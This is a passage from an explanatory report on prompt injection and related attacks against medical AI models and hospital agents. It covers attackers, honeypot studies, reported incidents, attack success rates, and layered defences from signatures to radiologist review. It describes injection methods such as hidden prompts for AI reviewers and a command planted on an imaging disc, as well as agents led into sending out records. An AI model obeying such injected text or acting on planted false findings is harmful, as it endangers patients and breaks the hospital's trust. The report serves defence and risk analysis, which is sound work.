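*VSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2025) compared text and image attacks on the same medical models, using more than 30,000 test cases made from chest X-rays. Two AI models scored how badly each answer went wrong. The score for prompt injection rose by 0.74 standard deviations on average, while the score for getting around a model's safeguards with an image rose by 0.06. This is weak evidence that text attacks are more effective, because the image changes were mostly generic noise and patterns, not perturbations calculated against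 a model, and the text was in the user's question. The paper also reports inconsistent figures for how well its judges agreed, with a correlation above 0.82 on every measure in one place and between 0.22 and 0.76 in another.

Prompt injection adds little for an intruder who controls the image archive. That intruder can alter the scan itself, which deceives both the radiologist and the model. Injected text leaves the real tumour visible, so a radiologist who reads the scan can still find it. The intruder would mainly choose injection because it takes less work, or because nobody at the hospital checks the model's answers carefully.

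But the argument doesn't cover people who can only add text, such as an outside clinic that sends a letter. The clinic could already lie in the letter, so injection gives it new power only if the model accepts something a careful doctor would dismiss, or follows an order the doctor would ignore. The experiments on patient records found that models sometimes do both. But those experiments mostly didn't give the same text to doctors, so we can't tell from them how much power injection adds to an ordinary lie.

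Prompt injection probably takes less skill than altering a scan, though by a shrinking margin. In 2019 an attacker had to train image-generating software to produce a convincing tumour, but newer generators can work from a written description. Hiding text from a radiologist while keeping it readable to a model also takes more skill than typing a sentence into a form. Nobody seems to have measured how well an untrained person would manage any of these attacks.

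The number of patients affected depends more on where the false material ends up than on the type of attack. Malicious software on the image network could in principle alter every scan passing through it, although Mirsky and colleagues intercepted only scans of the dummy. A poisoned library is the best-documented way to reach many patients with a few false entries. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a false case appeared among the five closest matches in 0.01% of searches before its image was altered and in 5% afterward. A sentence in one person's record normally affects only that person, unless staff or software copy it elsewhere.

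Injected text differs most clearly from the other attacks when the model is an agent. A false tumour might lead an agent to book an unnecessary biopsy, the ordinary response to a tumour. With injected text, an attacker can order the agent to do something unrelated to the patient's condition, such as sending out someone else's records. Such orders sometimes worked in Liam Kearns's test with invented patients, though much less often after the redesign. The studies of altered scans, perturbations and poisoned libraries measured diagnoses, answers and reports, not actions.

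## Who would attack, and what attackers have been seen doing

The Technical University of Denmark ran two honeypots that imitated exposed image archives, each for about a year. Most visitors only checked that the server responded, and a few searched for patients. Nobody is known to have tried to add a file, which an injection attack through an archive would require.

### Two decoy archives

*DICOMHawk* (Elzer, Mongardini and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer honeypot. It ran for 424 days, from June 2025 to August 2026, on the university's network and on a rented server in New York. The researchers added a third copy in Frankfurt in January. The honeypot held real scans from a public research collection under invented patient names, and visitors could search, download and upload. The researchers also planted passwords and tracking links that would alert them if anyone used them.

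Yaben and colleagues ran an older honeypot, Dicompot, over much of the same period. The table includes the label that Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, gave each honeypot.

| | Dicompot | DICOMHawk |
|---|---|---|
| Time online | 324 days | 424 days |
| DICOM sessions | 4,998 after filtering | 9,889 |
| Connection tests | 212 | 66 |
| Searches for patients or studies | 15 | 26 |
| Scans requested | 0 | 1 |
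| Files stored by visitors | Not possible | 0 |
| Shodan's label | Honeypot | Medical device |

The honeypot Dicompot logged 23,405 sessions before filtering, because it records almost any attempt to connect as a DICOM session. Filtering removed 57% of the cloud sessions and 83% of those on the university network, where one of the university's own scanners was causing regular spikes. The raw university count was about six times too high, so unfiltered honeypot logs are a poor measure of how often people attack imaging systems.

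Elzer and colleagues report 67 medical-related attacks from 15 addresses, but they define attacks broadly. They count any DICOM command beyond a connection test (27 attacks) and any login attempt with a medical theme (40). One university address sent 15 of the 27 commands and a second university sent two, so most of them were probably academic scanning. Another visitor used a commercial image viewer from a home internet connection, which suggests a curious or malicious person rather than a script.

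The 40 login attempts were among 76,614 that failed on the honeypot's web page, nearly all of them automated guesses aimed at unrelated software. Eighteen of the 40 came from an Indian medical institute, and others used the names of departments or nursing roles. Elzer and colleagues suggest the attempts reflect either half-hearted probing or a habit of using weak passwords in healthcare. Some may have come from hospital staff who thought they had reached their own archive. No login succeeded, and nobody triggered the planted links or used the planted passwords.

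### Did attackers recognise the decoys?

Dicompot received connection tests from 131 addresses, but only three sources searched it, and an academic scanner sent 12 of the 15 searches. Yaben and colleagues suspect that skilled attackers recognised the decoy and left, in which case the honeypot failed to record what the most important visitors would do. Dicompot is easy to recognise because Shodan publicly labels it as a honeypot. A simpler explanation is that few people who come across an image archive want anything from it.

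DICOMHawk allows a rough test because Shodan classified it as a real medical device. During the 86 days when researchers compared the two decoys, DICOMHawk received 18% more sessions a day than Dicompot on the university network and 48% more in the cloud. Yet visitors sent it only five searches, compared with four for Dicompot. The more convincing decoy attracted more visits but hardly any more attacks, which favours the simpler explanation.

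The numbers are too small to settle the question. One visitor searched DICOMHawk for a name that no patient would have, possibly to see whether the server would return a fake result, so some people may well check for decoys. The two honeypots also shared some visitors, so their results aren't independent evidence. Elzer and colleagues mention another team's honeypot that logged 14,831 entries in three months of 2025 but received no DICOM commands.

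Data from three servers can't rule out rare events either. The DICOMHawk servers recorded visits for a combined total of roughly two and a half years, allowing for a logging failure in late 2025. If strangers tried to store a file on each exposed server once a year on average, the chance of seeing no attempt in that time would be about 8% (e⁻²·⁵ ≈ 0.08). Across the nearly 4,000 servers in the Danish scan, that rate would mean thousands of attempts a year.

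None of the servers was inside a hospital, which is a more basic limitation. Someone who wants to change a particular patient's scan has no reason to visit a server in a university or a commercial data centre. The honeypots provide decent evidence that strangers are not routinely planting files in whatever archives they find, but almost none about an attacker who deliberately targets a hospital.

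### What criminals do to hospitals

Criminals often attack hospitals, mainly for money. The FBI recorded 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US healthcare in 2025, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). That total of 642 incidents compares with 447 in financial services, the next-highest sector. TechTarget's *FBI IC3* gives only 278 ransomware attacks. Since 278 is exactly 460 minus 182, one of the two sources is probably wrong about whether 460 includes the breaches. Both rank healthcare first, and both count only incidents that victims reported to the FBI.

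John Riggi, the association's cybersecurity adviser, blames foreign gangs, most of them Russian-speaking, for the vast majority of the ransomware attacks. He says the gangs choose healthcare because delays endanger patients, which pressures hospitals to pay.

The 2021 attack on Ireland's health service shows how severe that pressure can be. AuntMinnieEurope reports that someone clicked on a phishing email in March, and about eight weeks later ransomware hit all 54 acute hospitals. O'Grady, in *Oral and Poster Abstracts of the 13th ISNS European Regional Meeting*, dates the attack to the early hours of 14 May and identifies the ransomware as Conti. The health service switched off all its IT systems to contain the damage, so staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones.

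Hospitals sent junior radiologists to electronics shops for external hard drives, and radiologists wrote each report by hand in three copies. The decryption key appeared after a week. Radiology was among the first services due to be restored, but full recovery took more than four months, according to *A resilient workforce*. The review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes five cancer patients whose tumours had time to regrow because the attack interrupted their radiotherapy. In these accounts, patients were at risk because staff couldn't access their data, and there are no reports that the attackers altered it.

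Attacks like this one also help to explain Po-Hao Chen's remark that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Ransomware usually hits a whole hospital, and the statistics record it as an attack on the hospital. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, from a medical physicists' association, gives an example from 2020 at a hospital in the network of the Cleveland Clinic, where Chen works. Radiologists there viewed images on the scanners' own screens, stored them on discs and wrote their reports on paper. Afterwards, staff had to send the images to the PACS by hand and dictate the reports again. The attack disrupted radiology, but it would not appear in any count of attacks on radiology. Dictating the reports again could also have introduced innocent mistakes of the kind that can later mislead a model.

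### Extortion groups

Ransomware gangs have a clear motive and a long record of breaking in, but prompt injection doesn't suit their business well. They get victims to pay by encrypting systems, which everyone notices immediately, whereas a misleading sentence in a patient's record stops working once someone notices it.

Renato Cuocolo describes a possible scheme in which a criminal would use that secrecy for extortion, corrupting a little data and selling the list of what is true. The attacker would lock nothing and would announce the damage only after doing it. Cuocolo argues that a hospital would have no clean way to remove false images once they had spread into earlier scans, reports and training data. A model trained on them would have to be retrained and revalidated, which would cost far more than an ordinary software patch.

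This is a prediction with no known case, and the scheme has some weaknesses as a way to make money. A hospital that buys a decryption key soon learns whether it works, but it couldn't tell whether the attacker's list of corrupted files was complete, so it would probably have to check everything anyway. A hospital with an older, clean copy of its archive could also find many of the changes by comparing the two, unless the attacker had waited until the backups contained them too.

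A gang could also falsely claim to have altered scans. The hospital would still have to investigate, and doctors might distrust the archive in the meantime. This bluff seems more likely than actual tampering because it takes almost no effort, although the gang would probably have to prove that it had been inside the network.

Gangs may find injection more useful for getting a hospital's agent to send them records than for altering diagnoses, since only the theft would fit what they already do. Speakers at the European Congress of Radiology warned that a successful injection uses the agent's own permissions, which may be much wider than those of the person who wrote the document containing it.

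### Insiders

Staff have the easiest access, and some of them misuse it. In 2026, up to 12 November, health organisations sent the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, more than 300 reports of unauthorised access (*UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping*, 2026). The reports include staff looking up people they know and sharing information with others. The ICO wrote to over 200 health service leaders about the problem, but its warning doesn't mention anyone changing a record.

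Money can be a motive too. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Cautions Healthcare Worker After Princess of Wales Incident*, reports that a hospital worker tried to sell a royal's medical records and received a caution. The worker was selling secret information, so altering the records would have been pointless.

Snooping may dominate the reports partly because it is easier to catch. Hospitals can use access logs to identify a nurse who opened a neighbour's file without treating the neighbour, but not one who wrote something false about a patient in their care.

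An insider who can enter false facts in a record has little need for injection, and neither does an intruder who controls the archive. Injection would mainly tempt insiders who can add a comment but can't change a diagnosis or test result, or who want an agent to do something their own accounts don't allow. The audit trail would probably deter many of them, since the hospital knows who was logged in.

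### People with something to gain

The best-documented case of self-interested prompt injection comes from academic publishing. Some reviewers use language models to help judge papers, and some authors have tried to exploit this. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, Tugba Akinci D'Antonoli cited at least 17 papers, from institutions around the world, that contained hidden prompts for AI reviewers. In the example shown there, the authors used text that a human reader would not see to ask for a favourable review.

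These authors were entitled to submit their papers and didn't break into anything. They wanted a particular verdict and suspected that a machine would help to reach it. It isn't clear whether any of the papers got better reviews as a result, but the authors evidently thought it was worth trying, even with their names attached.

Some people who send documents to hospitals and insurers are in a similar position, such as a claimant who wants a scan to look worse than it is, or the clinic seeking payment in Finlayson and colleagues' example. But most patients want the right diagnosis and would only hurt themselves by misleading the model. The temptation to mislead a model is therefore probably greatest where it helps decide payments, disability benefits or fitness for work, and much weaker in ordinary diagnosis.

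Claimants could also fake the image itself. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, summarises a study in which neither radiologists nor AI models could reliably tell generated X-rays from real ones. It lists fraudulent lawsuits among the risks but doesn't identify an actual case. A claimant who could make a fake X-ray might prefer it to prompt injection because it would also work on a human assessor.

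The difference in the record may exist partly because anyone can search published papers for hidden text, as people did, while outsiders can't search referral letters or insurance claims. Similar attempts there could go unnoticed for years. People with a stake in the result seem the most likely to try injection, because they can supply the text legitimately and often have no stronger method.

### Suppliers and states

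Suppliers matter more as a way in than as attackers. In 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, which runs laboratory services for the NHS. Scroxton (2026), in *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, reports that another NHS body has confirmed that its patients' data was stolen in that attack. It can take two years to establish whose data criminals stole, so a few altered sentences could easily go unnoticed for as long.

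A supplier could also have a motive. A drug company would profit if a model recommended its product, as Gemma 3 did in the test by Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues. But a company with a hospital contract has a lot to lose if it is caught, and it can advertise legally. No supplier is known to have tried this.

States are probably the most skilled and patient attackers, and the least is known about them. TechTarget quotes the FBI's warning that state-sponsored groups target critical infrastructure in general, which is far too broad to be evidence about medical records. A state might want to harm a particular person or make a population distrust its hospitals. It could do either by altering scans or shutting down systems, and would choose injection only if it was harder to trace. Elzer and colleagues acknowledge that such groups would be more likely to attack real healthcare networks than the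 researchers' decoys, so the lack of sightings on the decoys is not reassuring.

### Has anyone injected a hospital's model?

As of early December 2026, no hospital, regulator or manufacturer appears to have publicly confirmed a prompt injection attack on a hospital's AI model. The OECD's *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026) describes the South Korean laboratory study of simulated patient chats rather than an attack on a hospital, although it appears in the same incident monitor.

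The closest thing to a real case involves an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments. In autumn 2025, a researcher at the security company HiddenLayer noticed their own doctor using one. The tool was widely used and marketed as secure and fully compliant. HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026) reports that the company's team found a serious weakness in two hours, combining hidden prompt injection with a conventional software flaw. HiddenLayer sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in making the finding sound dramatic. The word "breach" in the title is also misleading, since researchers found the weakness and no criminal is known to have used it. Still, this is better evidence than most laboratory studies that a product in clinical use can be vulnerable.

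AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* says that an NHS trust in the east of England confirmed an attack in which someone altered several hundred chest X-rays to mislead an AI tool. No trust, regulator or newspaper seems to have backed this up, and the site is anonymous and names neither the trust nor the manufacturer. Even if the attack happened, it used an adversarial perturbation rather than injected text.

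The AI incidents that hospitals disclose tend to involve data going to the wrong place. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). Weill Cornell Medicine discovered in September that someone had misused patient information in radiology research (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*).

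Such cases become public partly because hospitals have to tell patients about leaked data. A misleading line in a referral letter wouldn't leak any data. If a model followed the line and a radiologist corrected the draft, the radiologist would probably assume the AI had made an ordinary mistake, and the hospital would have no reason to announce anything. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence against large, disruptive injection attacks on hospitals, but poor evidence against small ones.

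## Defences from the archive to the clinician

A hospital can't wait for a confirmed attack before protecting its models, because a small attack would probably look like an ordinary mistake. Most experts advise several layers of protection, each of which should catch some of what the previous one missed.

How much layering defences helps depends on why the layers fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter misses one injected command in ten and a radiologist overlooks one wrong draft in five. If the two failures are unrelated, both will miss the same attack only 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). But a false diagnosis in normal clinical language contains no command for the filter to detect, so it always passes the filter, and the radiologist still misses 20% of the wrong drafts. A design with five layers against commands may have only one or two against a plausible lie or mistake.

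To test the defences, suppose the patient with the lung nodule brings a disc containing an earlier CT from another clinic and that clinic's report. Someone has added a command to the disc for any AI that reads the files. The report also says a biopsy found the nodule benign, but nobody took a biopsy. That could be a lie, or a doctor could have typed it into the wrong patient's report. The receiving hospital has a model that compares CTs and drafts reports, and an agent that arranges follow-up scans.

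### The data path

The first defence is to put the PACS on an isolated network, where it accepts connections only from the scanners, workstations and AI servers that need it. This keeps out nearly everyone who finds archives by searching the internet. But radiologists who read from home, companies that service the scanners and AI suppliers with models in the cloud all need access from outside, and someone has to keep track of each exception.

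Inside the network, mutual authentication requires machines to prove their identity instead of just giving a name that any caller can use. Each machine holds a secret key and a certificate from an authority the hospital trusts, which confirms that the matching public key belongs to that machine. Both machines prove they have their secret keys before they exchange any images. They can then encrypt the connection, so an intruder between them, like the one in the 2018 blood test demonstration, can't read the data or change it unnoticed. Few exposed archives use even basic encryption, and someone has to renew the certificates before they expire.

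The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 professional guideline, recommends encrypting data in transit and in storage. It also advises hospitals to restrict AI access to approved networks, devices and authenticated users, with a second login factor where feasible. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* considers these protections especially critical where AI tools connect to the archive or the patient record.

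These measures protect a connection. A digital signature protects the file itself, and keeps doing so for years after it arrives. The signer's software first computes a short fingerprint of the file, then uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature:

h = H(file), s = Sign(secret key, h)

The receiver recomputes the fingerprint h and uses the signer's public key to check that the signature s matches it. Changing one letter or pixel changes the fingerprint, so the check fails.

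DICOM lets a signer sign selected parts of a file instead of the whole. A PACS may have to correct a misspelled name, and it can do so without invalidating the signature if the name field is unsigned. But any unsigned field is open to tampering, so the signer has to decide in advance which fields the hospital will need to change. The hospital also has to check the signature before its software crops or resizes the image for the model, because the changed copy will no longer match the signature.

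A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that the content is honest or even that the signer read it. If a clinic signs a report with a false diagnosis, the signature is still valid, and a careless hospital may trust the diagnosis more because of it.

Renato Cuocolo also recommends embedding digital watermarks in both genuine and AI-generated images to record where they came from (MedicalExpo e-Magazine's *Do No Harm*). Watermarks are more useful against fake scans than against injected text. They are also easy to remove when the image generator is an open-weight model (AuntMinnieEurope), so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a scan is real.

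A hospital can also put a decoy PACS archive on its own network. Hardly any machine inside the hospital has a reason to contact it, so a connection is a much better sign of an intruder there than on the public internet. Staff would still have to filter out connections from their own equipment, as the Danish researchers did. A decoy also only detects people who explore the network, so it would miss a prompt injection in a letter that a referring clinic sends to the correct address.

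The disc gets past all of this because a member of staff brings it in and copies it from a workstation that is allowed to store files. If the other clinic had signed its files, the signature would expose a command added afterwards, but not the false biopsy result, which was there when the clinic signed. Hospitals can't count on outside files being signed, so they have to design the next layer as if both pieces of text are still there.

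### The point of entry

Keen reports that Reza Forghani, who co-wrote the 2025 ACR/SIIM white paper, warned that the contents of USB drives and imaging discs should never enter a hospital's system without rigorous review. Forghani was talking about malware, but a virus scan won't detect misleading text.

The simplest protection against injection at this point is to give the model less data. To compare two CTs, a model may need the dates, the slice thickness and the body part, but probably not every comment field in the header. The import software can pass the model only the fields on a permitted list, while the doctor's copy stays complete. This works equally well against commands and false statements because the software doesn't have to judge what the text means. However, the model loses some context that might have improved the draft, and the list can't protect against injections in text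 the model needs, mainly earlier reports and the doctor's reason for the scan.

Text in the image is harder to deal with. OCR software can detect words and mask them or alert someone, but it may miss faint text that a vision-language model can read, and ordinary scans contain a lot of harmless writing. The audit of medical test questions by Wang and colleagues found only about one high-risk case for every 87 images with leftover text. A hospital's images would give a different ratio, but if a system raised an alarm at every word, staff would soon dismiss the alarms without looking. A more practical rule would ignore text in the places where a particular scanner normally writes it, but it would miss an attack that imitates the scanner's own text.

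The hospital should also record each item's author, the organisation it came from, how it arrived, and which software has changed it since. Cuocolo calls for this kind of chain-of-custody record for imaging datasets. FHIR has a resource type for this, called Provenance, but HL7 v2 has no general equivalent, so the information can get lost when a message passes between the two.

The American College of Radiology asks practices to document how DICOM, HL7 and FHIR data reach each model. It also encourages manufacturers to disclose which images or text a model used for a particular result. If manufacturers did this, a radiologist could see that a sentence in the draft came from an outside report on a disc. Disclosure may be the guideline's most useful suggestion for dealing with injection, although it's optional and the College doesn't present it as a security measure.

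Provenance records usually describe a whole document, so they don't show the origin of text that doctors copy from one note to another. Recording the origin of each sentence would solve this, but record systems would have to follow text through copying, editing and dictation.

In the example, the virus scan finds nothing on the disc. The list of permitted fields and the text detector may remove the command, depending on where it is. The clinic's report goes through because the model needs the earlier measurements to tell whether the nodule has grown. The false biopsy result therefore reaches the model too, ideally labelled as coming from outside.

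### The model and its filters

Developers increasingly train their models to resist injected commands. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained by rewarding successful attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Cuocolo told the European Congress of Radiology that imaging models could similarly learn to ignore the interference by training on attacked images (AuntMinnieEurope).

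General models have become much better at resisting prompt injection during 2026. The figures below come from the model developers' own tests and a test by the security firm Gray Swan, as reported by TechRepublic, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and an earlier VentureBeat article.

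| Model and task | Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | One attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | By the 200th attempt, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | By the 200th attempt, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, using a browser | Per attempt, no added safeguards | 31.5% |
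| Claude Opus 4.8, using a browser | Per attempt, safeguards on | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | After 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | After 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, using a browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | Average of OpenAI's tests | 3.77% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

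The tests differ too much to rank the companies. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's published results for the earlier GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks through connectors, the links between a model and outside services, while Anthropic broke its results down by setting. Comparisons within one company's results are still useful to a buyer. About a third of browser attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 alone, and almost none succeeded when Anthropic's extra safeguards were added. A hospital product built on the same model may not include those safeguards, so a buyer can learn little from the model's name about how well the product resists injection.

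Repeated attempts matter too, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten would succeed at least once 86% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.178)¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

The measured rate was still below that by the 200th attempt, probably because some of the test scenarios were easy to attack and in others nearly every attack failed. A patient who writes one letter gets few attempts, but the attack gets another chance each time an agent opens that letter for a new task. In the same article, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which is a good reason to give a hospital model a narrow job.

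These results concern attacks on agents through sources such as webpages, emails, files and code. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the odds of a breach in real use. The results also provide very little evidence about false medical statements, which misled GPT-5.4 and other recent models in *MedMisBench* even when no command accompanied them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

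Separate filters mostly have the same blind spot, as the tests on exam questions showed. Checking a record's judgments against its findings works better, but can discard a correct specialist opinion. Filters also take time and money to run, and a false alarm can keep a harmless report from the radiologist who needs it.

If the command on the disc reaches a recent model, the model will quite likely ignore it. The false biopsy result is harder to stop because it comes from a doctor, it bears directly on the question, and the images can't disprove it. A CT taken before a biopsy looks the same whether or not the biopsy ever happened. The model drafts a report that calls the nodule benign and recommends no further scans.

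### Permissions

Brendan Kelly proposes a rule for AI agents that assumes some injections will work. When an agent reads anything, "its permissions should drop to the level of the author of that information" (MedicalExpo e-Magazine). Under this rule, an AI triage system that reads data from a family doctor's database would lose high-level access to the image archive and the scheduling system.

Written as sets of permitted actions, the rule is:

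R = R₀ ∩ R₁ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

One defence reduces an AI agent's permissions as it reads. The agent keeps only those of its original permissions that are shared by everyone who wrote something it has read. An outside clinic can't open other patients' records, so an agent that has read a letter from that clinic can't open them either, whatever the letter tells it to do. The clinic therefore can't use the agent to do anything it couldn't do itself.

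In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba described a "low-water-mark" policy, in which a program's trust level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it reads. A well-known drawback is that the level never rises again, so a program that reads widely ends up unable to do its job. Hospital agents would soon have this problem, since those in the Charité simulation usually opened the document with the misleading statement. An agent that had read a patient's questionnaire would be left with the patient's permissions, which don't include saving draft reports or booking CT scans.

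A common defence is to separate reading from acting. One model, which has no tools, reads the documents and fills in a form with restricted fields, such as the size of the nodule in millimetres and the recommended interval before the next scan. A second program sees only the form and books the appointment. An injected order to send records elsewhere can't reach the second program because the form has no field for it. But a false "benign" is a valid entry, and the second program would act on it. Liam Kearns's redesigned application was also vulnerable to false diagnoses. Because the form leaves out anything its designers didn't foresee, unusual cases still need a person.

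Alternatively, the hospital can let the agent propose any action and have staff approve those that exceed its reduced rights. This keeps the agent useful, but staff who approve fifty harmless bookings a day may approve a harmful one without reading it.

Kelly's rule also depends on accurate records of who wrote the text an agent reads. If a doctor has copied a patient's words into the notes, the agent keeps the doctor's rights after reading them, because the notes are recorded as the doctor's.

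Behrends reports Kelly's view that this approach might have greatly limited the damage from the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service. That may be true of least privilege in general, the older principle of giving every person and program only the access they need. The rule about agents seems unlikely to have helped much, because a person opened the phishing email and the ransomware spread without AI.

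With Kelly's rule in place, the agent that has read the other clinic's report can't cancel the patient's next CT or send anyone's records out of the hospital, even if the command fooled the model. But the model can still write drafts, so the nodule is still described as benign in the draft that goes to a radiologist for signature.

### The radiologist's review

The American College of Radiology advises against permanently storing AI output unless a physician has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. It also recommends that only people who can accurately judge the output use the technology. Nearly every other proposal ends with a human check too, so these defences depend heavily on how well people carry out that check.

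The evidence is discouraging. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists used 90 chest X-rays to decide whether patients needed a follow-up CT. They read the same X-rays first without AI and then with fake AI results, some deliberately wrong. They missed 2.7% of the relevant abnormalities without AI and 33% when the supposed AI wrongly cleared the patient. The figure was 20.7% when the program drew a box around suspicious areas. Only four X-rays had this kind of error, so the percentages are rough, but the increase is large.

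*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a similar effect in 27 radiologists. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the supposed AI suggested it, but only about 20% of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to about 45%.

Neither study used drafted reports or injected text. Errors in a draft might be easier to catch, because a draft contains more statements and they can contradict each other, or harder, because the reader has to check every sentence. Still, both studies suggest that a person's check is not independent if they see the AI's answer first.

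A hospital can restore some of that independence by having radiologists record their own main findings before they open the draft. The software then compares the two and flags any disagreements for a second look. This uses up some of the time the drafting model was supposed to save. A hospital that doesn't have time to do this for every scan could reserve it for drafts based partly on outside documents, which again requires provenance records.

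The College also suggests monitoring how often doctors override or change AI results. A very low rate could mean that the model is excellent or that doctors have stopped checking. Airports test whether baggage screeners are checking by occasionally showing a fictitious weapon on their machines and recording whether the screener reports it. Hospitals could test doctors the same way with deliberately wrong drafts, preferably in a training system, where nobody can sign one by accident.

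Training may help a little. Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence*, cautioned that radiologists may not be aware enough of AI's particular security risks. Cuocolo wants radiologists to join the teams that test a hospital's systems by attacking them, because some manipulations are only obvious to someone with clinical knowledge. But in the 2019 experiment on altered CTs, radiologists misread most of the fakes even after a warning. AuntMinnieEurope's account of the congress session also raises the worry, without data, that people who rely on AI for years will lose the skill to correct it.

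In the example, the radiologist compares the new CT with the old images from the disc. If the nodule has grown, the reassuring draft should look wrong. If it hasn't, neither scan shows whether a biopsy took place, so the radiologist would have to notice that the statement came from another clinic's report and call to ask for the pathology result. Even after five layers of protection, the patient's safety may depend on that call, and on whether the draft shows its sources clearly enough to prompt it.

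### Delay, lost labels and old scanners

Every check takes time, which matters when a patient needs urgent imaging, for example after a stroke. Cuocolo acknowledged that watermarking and similar measures add cost and delay. Kelly suggested a hybrid set-up as the default, with urgent processes running on computers inside the hospital and less urgent work in the cloud. Local computers avoid the delay of sending scans away, but they may run old software with known flaws, so the hospital has to maintain them.

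The delay is probably a weaker objection than it sounds. Software can verify signatures and drop unneeded fields quickly. Human approval takes longer, but it matters less for a tool that only looks for a blocked artery and moves the scan up the list, because that tool can work from pixels alone, without the patient's old letters. If the tool is wrong, the scan waits its normal turn or moves ahead of others. That can still harm someone, so a doctor who suspects a stroke should be able to go ahead without the tool.

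Masking text can remove useful information. A left or right marker can prevent an operation on the wrong side, and a pathologist's label often contains the correct diagnosis. The hospital should therefore keep the original for the doctor and mask only the model's copy. It could also run the model on both versions and flag the case if the answer changes. This doubles the computation and will flag many correct labels along with the false ones, but it lets the radiologist know that the model's answer depends on the text in the image.

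Losing the label hardly matters for a model that offers a second opinion on a slide, but a model that drafts reports needs the patient's history more. If every earlier diagnosis were removed, it could not mention a cancer that the patient had five years ago.

Old equipment is the hardest of these problems to fix. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk* (Hardner, 2026), Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI cites the ACR/SIIM white paper's figure of seven to ten years for the average life of an imaging machine, and mentions some that are around 20 years old. Rad AI sells cloud software, so Giannikopoulos has a reason to stress the risks of older systems, but nobody disputes that scanners last a long time. Many predate modern security requirements, and a hospital won't replace a working CT scanner just because the scanner can't sign its files.

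A hospital can put a small gateway next to the scanner to encrypt and sign images on the scanner's behalf. The short cable between them stays unprotected, and Mirsky and colleagues placed their device at that point in 2019. The gateway should therefore be in the same room as the scanner, and staff need to lock that room at night.

### What professional bodies and regulators ask for

The ACR/SIIM white paper of August 2025 is mostly about conventional security. AuntMinnie reports that the paper's recommendations include encryption, backups, firewalls, disabled network ports and lists of permitted applications. For AI, the paper advises encryption, vendor compliance and "monitoring for adversarial threats", according to Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity*. That phrase could include injection, but neither account mentions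 it by name.

Benoît Desjardins recommends contracts that require vendors to report breaches and hand over their logs on request (Keen). These terms would help after a suspected injection, provided the logs contain everything the model read. Without the full input, investigators could hardly tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. Keeping that input means storing another copy of sensitive patient data, which also needs protection.

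Desjardins also wants vendors to supply a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside a product. Hospital staff could use it to check whether a device contains Mirth Connect or DCMTK, and so which security warnings apply, but not whether the model follows instructions in a referral letter.

The 2026 practice parameter deals more directly with AI. The College's council approved it in early May, according to SIIM (2026). It recommends that each practice set up a governance group, keep an inventory of its models, test each one on local data and monitor it afterwards. It also recommends additional oversight, possibly including an ethics board, for generative models that the FDA doesn't regulate. The guideline never mentions prompt injection. It doesn't cover AI that only handles business processes such as scheduling, so a booking agent that reads referral letters might fall outside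 it. The guideline is also only advisory, and the College states that its practice parameters don't set a legal standard of care.

US law is more specific about conventional software flaws than about misleading text. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix vulnerabilities, provide updates and give the FDA a software bill of materials. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance on devices that use AI, which listed AI-specific threats including poisoned training data and inputs made to deceive a model. Prompt injection fits the description of deceptive inputs, although the FDA didn't use the term.

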